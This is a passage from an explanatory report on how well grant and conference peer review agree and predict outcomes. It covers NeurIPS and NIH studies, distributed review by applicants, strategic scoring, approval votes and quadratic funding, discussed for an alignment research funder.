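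Committees agreed less when they chose fewer papers. In 2021 one committee in each pair recommended 29 papers for special presentations at NeurIPS and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The Alignment Project was more selective than NeurIPS, funding 7.5% of proposals, while NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions. At that rate, two panels would each choose 60 of 800 proposals. If their average scores correlated at 0.59 and were normally distributed, their lists would share only about 21 proposals, compared with four or five by chance.

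The NeurIPS scores also show why a funder should be careful about relying on agreement within a single panel. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance of the 2014 scores into 1.28 for the paper, 0.24 for reviewers' harshness and 1.27 for individual opinion. With harshness removed, the single-reviewer ICC would be 1.28 ÷ 2.55, or 0.50, and the average of three reviewers' scores should reach 0.75. But the two committees' scores correlated at only 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper influenced one another, so the model counted some of the committee's shared opinion as the paper's quality. Huang suspects the same problem in scores from ICLR, another machine learning conference.

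None of these studies covers alignment proposals. Conference reviewers judge finished papers, with results they can check, while a funding panel has to judge plans. There is also disagreement over which alignment problems matter, so the NeurIPS figures probably overstate the agreement to expect from an alignment panel, though these studies cannot show by how much.

### What changes agreement

Discussion makes members of a panel agree more with one another, but it does not seem to make different panels agree more. In the 2017 study, Pier and colleagues had four panels assess applications from the same pool. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports the results in Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 between individual reviewers before the meetings and 0.67 within panels afterwards, but −0.05 between panels. The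 recordings suggest that panels differed because each negotiated its own understanding of what a given score meant. With four panels and mostly strong applications, the negative figure is best read as roughly zero.

At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between committees was 0.575 for initial scores and 0.586 for final ones, so author responses and discussion barely changed it. Meetings can still be useful when one reviewer has found a flawed proof or earlier work that the others missed. They can be held remotely, since *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application* found no significant difference between the two formats in how widely panel members' scores varied.

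**Training** has mixed results. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested a short video on 75 public health professors. Those who watched it scored more accurately, agreed more with each other and spent longer reading the criteria, but they scored brief descriptions, not full proposals. A later review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training, cited by Hesselberg and colleagues, found no clear evidence that any method works.

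**Clearer criteria** are sensible but have less evidence behind them. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend them, along with example proposals that show what each score means, but expect only small gains. Forscher's team found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count. They agreed least about significance, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. A funder could raise agreement by giving more weight to track records, but might then miss good ideas from newcomers.

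Adding reviewers is the most dependable way to reduce split decisions. Using nine years of ICLR data, Huang estimates that going from two reviewers to four would reduce them by 5 to 8 percentage points, and from 30% to 24% in 2025. The real rates may be higher. When Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, it predicted a split rate of 22% with four reviewers, but the actual rate was 27% among papers that reached a decision.

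### Auditing a panel with a second panel

A funder can measure its own reliability by copying the NeurIPS design:

1. Choose a random sample of proposals before assigning reviewers.
2. Recruit twice the usual number of reviewers for each one and split them at random into two groups, with different chairs.
3. Keep the groups apart and don't tell them which proposals are in the sample.
4. Decide in advance what happens if they disagree. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw.
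5. Compare the average scores, the number of split decisions and the overlap between the two lists of winners.

The number of splits is hard to interpret without knowing how many would occur by chance. If two panels each fund a share *p* of the proposals at random, they will split on 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) of them on average. At a funding rate of 7.5% that is 13.9%, so the panels would still agree on about 86% of proposals. The correlation between the panels' average scores is easier to interpret.

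Having a second committee review 10% of submissions added about 10% to the NeurIPS workload, but a small funder needs to sample a larger share. If the correlation between the two panels' scores were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.70 with 40 proposals and from 0.34 to 0.63 with 100. With ten proposals, the estimate would be almost useless. A second panel for 40 full proposals takes 480 hours if each proposal gets four three-hour reviews. Rereading 100 first applications at half an hour each takes only 50 hours, so the first cut is the easier place to start. Applicants should answer both panels with equal care. Some NeurIPS authors replied in detail only to the committee that had given them better scores.

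Without a second panel, a funder can still calculate the ICC from the separate scores that reviewers submit before they talk. The calculation uses the variance of scores within each proposal, averaged over all proposals, and the variance of the proposals' average scores. If these are 1.5 and 1.0, and each proposal has three reviewers, chance contributes 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5, to the variance of the averages. That leaves 0.5 for real differences between proposals, so the single-reviewer ICC is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.5), or 0.25. This method requires no extra reviews, but the funder must have kept the original scores. It also doesn't measure how the discussion affected the final decision.

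*Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) covers how to convert reliability into an error rate. With a reliability of 0.51 and 60 grants for 800 proposals, only about 27 of the 60 winners would also be chosen by an unlimited number of similar reviewers, again assuming normal distributions. Many of the other 33 would be close to the funding line, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. A funder with results like these has little reason to treat the difference between rank 55 and rank 65 as real. To separate such proposals, it can save some of its reviewing budget for extra readings of those near the line.

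## Expert panels: how well scores predict results

Extra reviewers make a ranking more stable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting the references. The committees would agree perfectly, but that wouldn't make their choices any better. Cortes and Lawrence also suggest that it may be better for reviewers to make different mistakes than the same ones, because then no single type of paper loses every time. An alignment researcher with an unfashionable idea has a better chance with several funders if the funders' reviewers don't all have the same blind spot.

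### How reliability limits prediction

Classical test theory splits a score into two parts. One is the consensus, meaning the average score the proposal would get from an unlimited number of similar reviewers. The other is error, which has nothing to do with the proposal's value. Only the consensus can predict anything, so:

predictive validity = correlation between consensus and value × √reliability

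Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, this gives the square-root ceiling on validity, about 0.71 for three reviewers with a combined reliability of 0.5.

The formula also shows how much extra reviewers can help. If the three reviewers' average score has a validity of 0.3, the consensus correlates with value at 0.3 ÷ 0.71, or 0.42, and adding more reviewers of the same kind can't raise validity above that. To do better, the funder needs better-informed reviewers, better questions or more information about the project.

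All this assumes that disagreement is entirely error. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2025), in *Registered report protocol*, point out that some of it is desirable, because reviewers bring different expertise. A specialist who spots a flaw that others miss can predict better than the ceiling for a typical reviewer, but it is hard to know in advance which dissenter to trust. Hesselberg and colleagues still regard low agreement as a threat to validity, and compare it to a thermometer whose two readings differ by 3°C.

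### The dispute over NIH grants

The largest test of a grant panel's predictions covers 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Two economists compared each grant's percentile score (lower is better) with the publications, citations and patents that followed. To find out whether reviewers learned anything from the proposals or only rewarded applicants' past success, they compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution.

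A score about ten points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. Before any adjustment, the citation gap was 19%, so the applicants' records explained only a small part of it.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If you took one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly stood out from those with worse scores.

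Both results can be true. In the reanalysis, each one-point improvement in percentile score went with 9.6 more citations on average. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, their scores would have averaged about five points better than the whole group's. That comes to about 48 extra citations per grant, or around 16% of the mean of 291 for all grants in the original data. A funder should want that gain, but the scores are nearly useless for predicting how any one project will turn out, because individual grants differ by hundreds of citations.

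The 16% may also be too high. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of each award, and citations became more common during the same decades that NIH became more selective. Recent grants therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, regardless of the reviewers' skill. The economists avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year.

### What funded projects cannot show

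Both analyses left out the rejected applications. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) illustrates the problem with a test for selecting trainee pilots. Test scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training among all applicants, but at only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13%. As with agreement on shortlisted proposals, the correlation was lower because the remaining candidates were too alike, not because the test had become worse. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

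NIH's data have the same gap. Of 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, NIH funded 17%, and 97% of the funded ones had scores of 30 or better. The few exceptions weren't chosen at random. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at NIH, explain that its institutes look for promising projects among the applications with worse scores and negotiate changes before funding them. About 15% of the grants were funded out of score order in this way. Reviewers had scored the original plans, not the improved projects that researchers carried out. In the economists' data, the rare grants with scores worse than 50 did better than their scores suggested, so the officials probably chose well.

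A standard correction for restriction of range gives a rough estimate of how well scores would predict outcomes across all applications. Fang's result amounts to a correlation of about 0.09 within the top fifth. If scores and outcomes are normally distributed and linearly related, that implies about 0.19 across all applications. The true figure could be higher, because the same correction applied to the pilots gives only 0.39, when the original correlation was 0.64. It could also be lower, because of the trend in citations. With a correlation of 0.19, a funder choosing 60 of 800 proposals would get average outcomes 0.36 standard deviations better than a random draw, compared with 0.57 for a correlation of 0.3.

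Studies that include rejected applicants find more evidence that panels can predict results, but they are harder to interpret. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018) reviewed 48 studies of whether funding decisions matched measures of research performance. Of the studies with an unfunded comparison group, 91% found at least some predictive ability, compared with 71% of those without one. But the differences between funded and rejected applicants were often small, and the best rejected applicants often had records as good as those of funded applicants. Estimates based on researchers' publication records put the share of mistaken rejections between 32% and 48%.

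Funded applicants also have the money, which may itself lead to more papers. Comparing people who only just won with people who only just lost helps separate out this effect. Among 1,699 such applicants to programmes in Europe and North America, later papers had similar citation rates in both groups. That suggests a grant does little to raise the citation rate of a researcher's papers, at least near the funding line, though it could still increase the number of papers.

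Lindner and Nakamura argue that a proper test would fund projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores. This is expensive. If the panel's validity was 0.3, an alignment funder that made 60 ordinary grants would also have to fund about 30 randomly chosen rejects to have close to a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference in outcomes between the two groups. It would also need an outcome measure with little noise. A cheaper option is to ask applicants for permission to contact them in three years, and then find out what the rejected ones did anyway.

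### Rejected papers at NeurIPS

Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 and found 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones elsewhere. By 2021, reviewers' quality scores correlated at 0.22 with the logarithm of citations for those 680 papers, but at only 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests restriction of range as the likely reason for the low correlation among accepted papers. This explains much of the difference, since a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones even if the relation were equally strong at every level. The observed correlation among accepted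 papers was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.15, so reviewers may be somewhat worse at judging the stronger papers, but the data do not prove it.

The conference also asked reviewers whether a paper might have a major impact and how confident they were in their review. Both answers predicted citations better than the quality score did, although the two committees agreed less on them.

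| Reviewers' rating | Correlation between two committees | Correlation with citations (accepted papers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality, 1 to 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact, yes or no | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Confidence in the review, 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the quality score, which is most affected by restriction of range because it largely decided which papers were accepted. Still, a funder that kept only the question reviewers agreed on most would have discarded the two better predictors. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects clear writing, which makes a paper easier to cite. Confidence is less useful for judging grant proposals, since applicants can now use a language model to make their writing clear.

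### How reviewers treat novel ideas

Many researchers suspect that panels reject unusual ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real competition for research on endocrine disease at an American medical school. Each of 142 evaluators received 15 of the 150 short proposals at random and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing the applicants' names.

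To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal standard medical keywords, and the researchers counted how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. Using a straight-line fit that adjusted for the applicant's record, the topic and features of the text, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel. Scores actually rose with novelty at first and fell only at high levels, with the most novel fifth of proposals accounting for most of the penalty. Reviewers seem to prefer some novelty within familiar work to a real departure from it.

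This result uses only the 689 of 2,130 reviews that covered proposals from inside the university, because the others lacked data on the applicants. Boudreau and colleagues also acknowledge that the most novel proposals may actually have been worse on average, since novelty can't be assigned at random.

Random assignment does support the study's other finding, that evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it 0.86 points lower than those whose work was most distant. This is probably because experts see more of the problems. A funder that sends some proposals to specialists and others to generalists therefore puts the first group at a disadvantage, and hiding the applicants' names doesn't remove this disadvantage. Giving every proposal a similar mix of reviewers is safer.

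In the economists' NIH data, however, a score ten points worse was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%, compared with 15% fewer citations overall. So reviewers were not simply favouring safe, mediocre projects. But influential papers are not necessarily novel, and the data don't include any novel proposals that the panels rejected.

An alignment funder can check its own panel for bias against novel proposals by asking reviewers to score novelty separately. If overall scores drop sharply for the most novel tenth of proposals, the funder should reread those proposals before accepting the panel's scores. The drop may be deserved, since many new ideas are bad.

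### Ideas rated before and after the work

Reviewers can also be too generous to ideas that look new. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this with ideas for new ways of prompting language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from human researchers and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, without knowing which were which. They scored the AI's ideas higher for novelty and overall quality.

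Si and colleagues then had 43 of these ideas carried out, 19 human and 24 AI:

1. Each of 43 researchers chose preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without knowing its source.
2. The researchers had three months. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method.
3. Each wrote a four-page paper and submitted the code. The work took 103 hours on average.
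4. A group of 58 experts reviewed the results blind, with four or five reviews per project.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

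The AI ideas lost their lead on all four measures and finished slightly behind, though the final differences are not statistically significant when each idea's scores are averaged. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the other group's, and that difference is statistically significant on every measure. A funder that had trusted the first ratings would have preferred the AI ideas, with no benefit and perhaps some loss. Today's models may produce better ideas, but the reviewers' mistake matters more to a funder.

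The human ideas kept their average scores on three of the four measures, but an individual idea's score before the work barely predicted its score afterward. The correlation between the two overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Pooling the two groups gives about 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.33, so a true validity of 0.3 is still just possible. The later scores are also noisy. If both sets of ratings had a reliability of 0.5, even perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only 0.5.

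The written comments help explain the change. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see when it barely beat a simple alternative, needed too much computing power or had never been compared with a strong alternative. Some problems were visible from the start. One AI idea required data that did not exist. Six others included human evaluations that proved too slow or expensive, so the researchers used automatic ones. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

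Grant reviewers have some advantages over the reviewers in this study, because they can judge the team as well as the idea, and the people who wrote a proposal usually carry it out and can change course when something fails. Scores may also predict results differently for theoretical alignment work than for small prompting experiments, and only six of the 43 projects were about safety. But the reviewers' habit of assuming success could easily affect an alignment panel, so the funder can ask for separate scores for a project's value if it works and its chance of working.

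A fund can also pay for trials of close cases. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and $50 per review, which comes to about $2,870 per idea before computing costs. Alignment researchers would probably charge more. Even at $10,000 each, 20 trials would cost $200,000, which is reasonable for a fund of tens of millions if the ideas can be tested in a hundred hours, though many cannot be.

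### Citations as a test of alignment research

Most of this evidence uses citations to measure how research turned out. Gallo and Glisson found that 69% of studies used publication or citation measures, and only a quarter of studies used more than one kind of outcome. Lindner and Nakamura reject citations as a measure of scientific impact. They argue that authors tend to cite papers that support their case, and that striking positive results attract more citations than equally relevant studies that found little. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong.

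These faults would be especially damaging in alignment. Showing that a popular safety technique fails may be among the most useful results a grant can fund, but researchers may have little reason to cite it in later papers. People with no interest in safety can cite a method because it also makes models more capable. Companies may adopt a technique without publishing anything about it. Citations also arrive long before anyone knows whether a method works on much more capable systems.

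So reviewers may still be good at recognising valuable alignment work even if their scores correlate only weakly with citations. If scores correlate at 0.19 with citations, and citations at 0.5 with real value, the correlation between scores and value could mathematically be anywhere from −0.76 to 0.95. Most of that range is implausible, but we can't tell from citation studies where in it a panel falls.

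Citations are still useful as a warning. If a panel's scores predict neither citations nor anything else, the funder should not assume that they predict some deeper quality. A better test of scores for alignment proposals would combine several outcomes, such as whether another team reproduced the result, whether a laboratory used it, and how experts rate the finished work without seeing the original score. Si and colleagues used the last of these, which can give an answer within a year.

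### Removing weak proposals and ranking strong ones

Gallo and Glisson conclude from the literature that panels can separate poor proposals from better ones but struggle to tell good from excellent. The evidence that panels can identify poor proposals is fairly consistent. NeurIPS scores carried some information about rejected papers, and most studies that included unfunded applicants found that funded applicants did better. Gallo and Glisson also examined 227 biomedical awards of about $1 million each, a third of which had produced no publications by the time the awards closed. Awards with worse scores were more likely to have produced none, though the trend was weak.

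Scores predicted little among strong candidates in both Fang's reanalysis and the NeurIPS data, but some of this weakness would appear even if reviewers were equally skilled at every level. The economists found that the relation between scores and citations was steepest at the very top of the NIH scale, and Fang and colleagues also found that scores of 2 or better stood out. Panels may be able to recognise a few exceptional proposals but unable to rank the many good ones below them.

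In a pool of 800, the top 2% is 16 proposals and the top 20% is 160. If an alignment panel performed like NIH's, a funder with 60 grants could trust it to reject most of the pool and to pick out about 16 clear winners. The other 44 grants would have to come from the remaining 144 proposals in the top 20%, whose ranking would barely predict their results. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could stop at identifying the top fifth and leave the choice among those proposals to chance or the funder's priorities. An alignment funder might prefer to fund the 16 and use the freed time for trials or fresh opinions on the other 144.

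## Review by applicants and votes by open crowds

Getting fresh opinions on proposals takes more readers, and a funder with 800 applications can look for them among the several hundred applicants, who already work on the subject. Under *distributed peer review*, applicants review one another's proposals. Merrifield and Saari suggested this method for allocating telescope time in *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009), and several observatories and research funders have since tried it. An open vote also takes opinions from people who haven't applied. Both methods can give each proposal more readers than a panel can, but the readers are usually less expert, and some of them want a particular result.

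### How applicants review one another

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, is using distributed review for a call on sustainable AI technologies. The procedure comes from UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies Distributed Peer Review* (2026):

1. Each team names up to two members who can review.
2. UKRI checks eligibility and divides the applications into two pools. Reviewers from pool A assess only pool B, and the other way round.
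3. Each team receives 6 to 10 applications, none from its own institution. No two teams review each other.
4. Reviewers have four weeks to write a critique of each application and score it from 1 to 6.
5. Moderators look for scores without reasons and advise on which reviews to exclude. A team that misses the deadline loses its own application, unless it has a good excuse.

To keep any two teams from reviewing each other, a funder can arrange each pool in a ring. Team A1 reviews B1 to B8, A2 reviews B2 to B9, and so on. This means A1 to A8 review B8, so B8 reviews A9 to A16.

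The evidence for eight reviews per applicant is thin. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) describes a toy simulation of 100 applicants who couldn't tell apart proposals within ten places of each other. With eight reviews per applicant, the error in the final ranking had fallen to ten places. Real reviewers disagree much more than the simulated ones did.

### The Volkswagen Foundation trial

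The Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder independent of the carmaker, tested review by applicants on a programme for the humanities and social sciences. *Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the foundation's usual panel. All 140 proposals went through both systems, and the foundation funded any that won under either.

In the panel review, staff shortlisted 70 proposals and eight panellists graded them. The panel discussed 42 of these at a one-day meeting and recommended 11. In the applicant review, 323 applicants wrote four or five reviews each, 1,387 in total, so a typical proposal had about ten reviews. The foundation ranked proposals by a trimmed mean, which drops outlying scores before averaging, and took the top ten.

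| | Applicants | Panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total review time (hours) | 1,763 | 279 |
| Average per proposal (hours) | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| Duration (weeks) | 6 | 13 to 14 |
| Proposals chosen | 10 | 11 |

The hours come from a talk by Stafford (2025), one of the researchers. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 12.33 hours per proposal for the applicants' reviews, compared with 45 minutes to four hours for the panel's.

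Three proposals were on both lists. Two unrelated lists of this size would share about 0.8 proposals on average (10 × 11 ÷ 140), and would share three or more only about 3% of the time. So the applicants and the panel were responding to some of the same things. It's harder to tell whether three is low, because the foundation didn't run a second panel for comparison. At the level of agreement found at NeurIPS, two panels choosing 60 of 800 proposals would share about 35% of their choices, which is close to the 30% here.

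The applicants and the panel agreed more about which proposals to reject. Nine of the applicants' ten choices had made the panel's shortlist of 70, compared with five expected by chance, and eight had reached the panel discussion, compared with three.

The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* says that review time per person fell by around 60%. But many more people did reviews, so the applicants spent over six times as many hours in total as the panel and staff. This may still be worthwhile for a funder that can't find reviewers, since the applicants are unpaid.

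Stafford also simulated 500 reruns by resampling the applicants' reviews. On average, 5.49 of the ten winners won again. No proposal won every time, and 74% won at least once. A rerun with new reviewers would probably keep fewer winners, because the simulation reuses the opinions that picked them. More reviews help up to a point, but Stafford and Butters conclude in *A new model moves research in a more democratic direction* that no number would make the process completely consistent.

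Among applicants who answered a survey, 83% of the funded and 60% of the unfunded felt positive about taking part in such a call again. The foundation committed to a second round with the same comparison. So far it has reported only that submissions to that round rose by 18%. This suggests that compulsory reviewing didn't deter applicants, though growing competition for money could have hidden some deterrent effect.

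### Ten applicants against three experts

UKRI first tried the method on fellowships for early-career researchers who study how AI is changing science. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that the method saved about three months and was 53–65% faster than a typical UKRI call. The ICC rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. But Coe reports in *Metascience comes of age* that 66.2% of survey participants strongly disagreed that the process would find appropriate reviewers for their application. UKRI was satisfied enough to plan more distributed review for high-volume calls from October 2026.

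The largest body of evidence comes from ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, where each reviewer ranks ten proposals from best to worst. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared 8,086 proposals reviewed this way with those judged by earlier panels. When two applicants had read the same two proposals, they put them in the same order 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Panel members agreed about as often before they met. About 26% of proposals were ranked first by one reviewer and last by another, compared with the 41% expected if everyone had ranked at random.

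Agreement within panels rose to 63–71% after discussion, but, as at NIH, another panel might still have disagreed. The comparison is also confounded, because ALMA began hiding applicants' names from reviewers when it dropped panels. A smaller trial at the European Southern Observatory had a similar result. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) found that distributed review there was statistically the same as panel review.

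These results are easier to compare as intraclass correlations. If two reviewers' opinions correlate at *r* and follow a normal distribution, they will order a pair of proposals the same way with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

ALMA's 56–57% then gives an *r* of about 0.2. The Spearman-Brown formula supplies the other missing figures below.

| | Reviews per proposal | ICC of one reviewer | Reliability of the average |
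| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen (talk) | 9.9 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Volkswagen (abstract) | 9.9 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| UKRI fellowships | 9 | about 0.2 | 0.7 |
| ALMA | 10 | about 0.2 | about 0.7 |
| Austrian Science Fund experts | 3 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

The Volkswagen trial has two rows because the published accounts conflict. Stafford attributed 19% of the variation in scores to proposals and 9% to reviewers, while the abstract of the preprint *Applicants as reviewers* attributes 9% to proposals and 20% to reviewers. The results of the other two trials look more like Stafford's figures.

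One applicant is probably a somewhat less reliable judge than one expert, but eight to ten applicants together are more reliable than three experts. Higher reliability doesn't by itself make them better at picking good research. Eight applicants with an ICC of 0.2 have a combined reliability of 0.67. The square root of that is 0.82, compared with 0.71 for three experts. The applicants therefore predict value better only if their consensus correlates with value at least 87% as strongly as the experts' consensus does. None of these trials compared the research that came out of the two lists, so nobody knows whether applicants meet that threshold.

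The limited evidence on whether inexperienced reviewers write worse reviews is mixed. When ALMA asked reviewers to rate one another's written comments, they rated 10% as low quality, with hardly any difference between students and senior researchers or between specialists and outsiders. However, only 21% of those eligible responded, and a clear, constructive review can still be wrong. At the European Southern Observatory, seniority and expertise affected review quality. Guidance may help newcomers. *Change the Funnel* cites a trial in which recruits from outside a conference's usual pool received guidance and wrote better-rated reviews than the regular reviewers.

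### Stopping applicants from marking down rivals

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, point out that when a funder ranks proposals by average score, selfish reviewers do best by giving every proposal they review the lowest mark, however good or bad their own proposal is. If reviewers must rank the proposals instead, they have to put one first, and the dishonest ranking that helps them most depends on where their own proposal stands.

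In a large pool, an applicant gains little by marking down rivals. If 60 of 800 proposals will win, an applicant who marks down eight will on average include 0.6 of a future winner (8 × 60 ÷ 800) and can climb at most eight places. The proposals marked down can lose much more. Suppose a proposal's ten scores are 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 8, which average 7.0. If one of the 8s becomes a 1, the average drops to 6.3. If the highest and lowest scores are left out, the average drops from about 7.1 to 6.75, so trimming removes nearly half of the damage. But trimming also removes the score of an honest reviewer who was the only one to notice a fatal flaw or to see why an odd idea might work.

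The two-pool system removes the motive to mark down rivals, provided that each pool has its own ranking and its own share of the grants. If the funder merges the two rankings, reviewers in pool A again gain from marking down proposals in pool B. With separate shares, some better proposals may miss out because one pool happens to be stronger. If 800 proposals were split at random and each half got 30 grants, about three of the top 60 proposals would lose out to slightly weaker ones in the other pool. With 140 proposals and ten grants in total, about one of the top ten would lose out. An alignment funder should split the proposals in each research area at random between the pools. If it put control research in one pool and theory in the other, each school would be judging the work it believes in least.

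Reviewers may also put in less effort when their reviews can't affect their own result. To prevent this, UKRI relies on moderators and the threat of disqualification. Merrifield and Saari wanted to compare each applicant's ranking of the proposals with the overall ranking and reward those who came close. This gives applicants a reason to read carefully, but also to guess what everyone else will like, which is bad for unusual proposals.

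Stelmakh and colleagues designed a statistical test for cheating that checks whether applicants' rankings help their own proposals more than random rankings of the same proposals would. The test looks for a pattern across all reviewers and doesn't depend on how they cheat. It could raise false alarms in alignment, because a theorist who sincerely thinks control research is pointless will rank control proposals low, which also helps the theorist's own proposal.

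### What it would mean for an alignment call

The Volkswagen reviews took 1.27 hours each on average. At that speed, eight reviews for each of 800 applications would take about 8,100 hours, or ten hours per applicant. The total is roughly 1,000 working days, about a tenth of the time applicants would already spend writing in a two-stage call. Every applicant, funded or not, would receive about eight reviews.

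Requiring applicants to review proposals also discourages mass applications, because someone who submitted 40 proposals would have to write 320 reviews. But they might well have a language model write them. UKRI allows reviewers to use generative AI only to polish their language, and this rule will be hard to enforce.

The main difficulty with using this method in alignment is that whoever applies gets to decide. If half of the applicants work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, then about half of the reviewers will too, unless the funder balances the assignments. A fashionable topic would therefore attract reviewers who support it. Stafford and Butters have a related doubt about calls whose proposals cover very different subjects. The Alignment Project was such a call, funding economists as well as computer scientists.

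Applicants would also see their rivals' unpublished ideas. In the humanities, the main risk is that someone steals a project, but an alignment proposal may describe a training method that a competing company could use or a way to defeat a safety measure. The funder would therefore have to send some proposals only to vetted readers.

Review by applicants seems best to try at the first cut. The applications are short, reading them is the work the funder is least able to take on, and the Volkswagen results suggest that applicants and panels agree most about which proposals to reject. People interviewed in that trial also proposed having applicants review first and a panel second.

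### Approval votes and pairwise comparisons

An open vote could bring in thousands of readers, if the voters actually read the proposals. In an *approval vote*, each person ticks every proposal worth funding. Nobody reads 800 proposals, so the funder should compare the share of each proposal's readers who approved. If the funder counts total ticks instead, the most advertised proposals will win. Comparing shares takes many votes. If 50% of readers approve of one proposal and 60% approve of another, each proposal needs about 200 readers before the gap is twice its standard error, which comes to 160,000 readings for 800 proposals. Fewer readings are still enough to identify proposals that almost nobody likes.

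In a *pairwise comparison*, a voter reads two proposals and picks the better one. A common way to turn the picks into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

When voters compare proposals in pairs, a proposal twice as strong as another should win two comparisons in three. Strict and lenient voters count the same because everyone has to choose one of the two, but a proposal that wins every comparison may still not deserve a grant. Voters don't need to compare every possible pair. If each of 800 proposals appears in ten comparisons, there are 4,000 comparisons and 8,000 readings. Asking people to rank ten proposals at a time, as ALMA does, takes the same number of readings, but every ten readings yield 45 pairwise orderings instead of five. The 45 aren't independent,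 but they still hold more information than the five.

*Alignment Fellowship* describes a vote that one donor considered using to choose about three people for two years of unrestricted alignment funding. Every member of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, would have one vote and could pass it to someone else. Several commenters disliked the idea. They expected campaigning and thought researchers would start posting on the forum to win votes. One added that being good at research doesn't make someone good at judging who else will be.

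Another commenter suggested weighting votes by trust, with an algorithm called EigenTrust. The organiser picks a few respected people from different schools of thought and divides all the weight among them. Each of them divides their weight among the people whose judgement they trust, those people do the same, and the process repeats until the weights stop changing. If one person gives Bo 70% and Cy 30%, Bo's opinion of the next person counts for more than twice as much as Cy's. A newcomer can gain weight quickly if one well-known researcher is impressed, and a thousand fake accounts get none unless a trusted person vouches for them. The organiser's choice of starting group still affects the result most.

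### Quadratic funding

In *quadratic funding* people vote with donations, and a sponsor adds money according to how many people gave. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2019), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, set out the rule. If the donations to a project are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, then

total funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

Ten people who give £10 each raise (10 × √10)², or £1,000, of which the sponsor pays £900. One person who gives £100 raises (√100)², or £100, and the sponsor pays nothing. The sponsor's contribution is the sum of a payment for every pair of donors. When donors give £10 each, the sponsor pays £20 per pair, and ten donors form 45 pairs, which makes £900. If the matches total more than the sponsor has, the usual remedy is to reduce them all in proportion.

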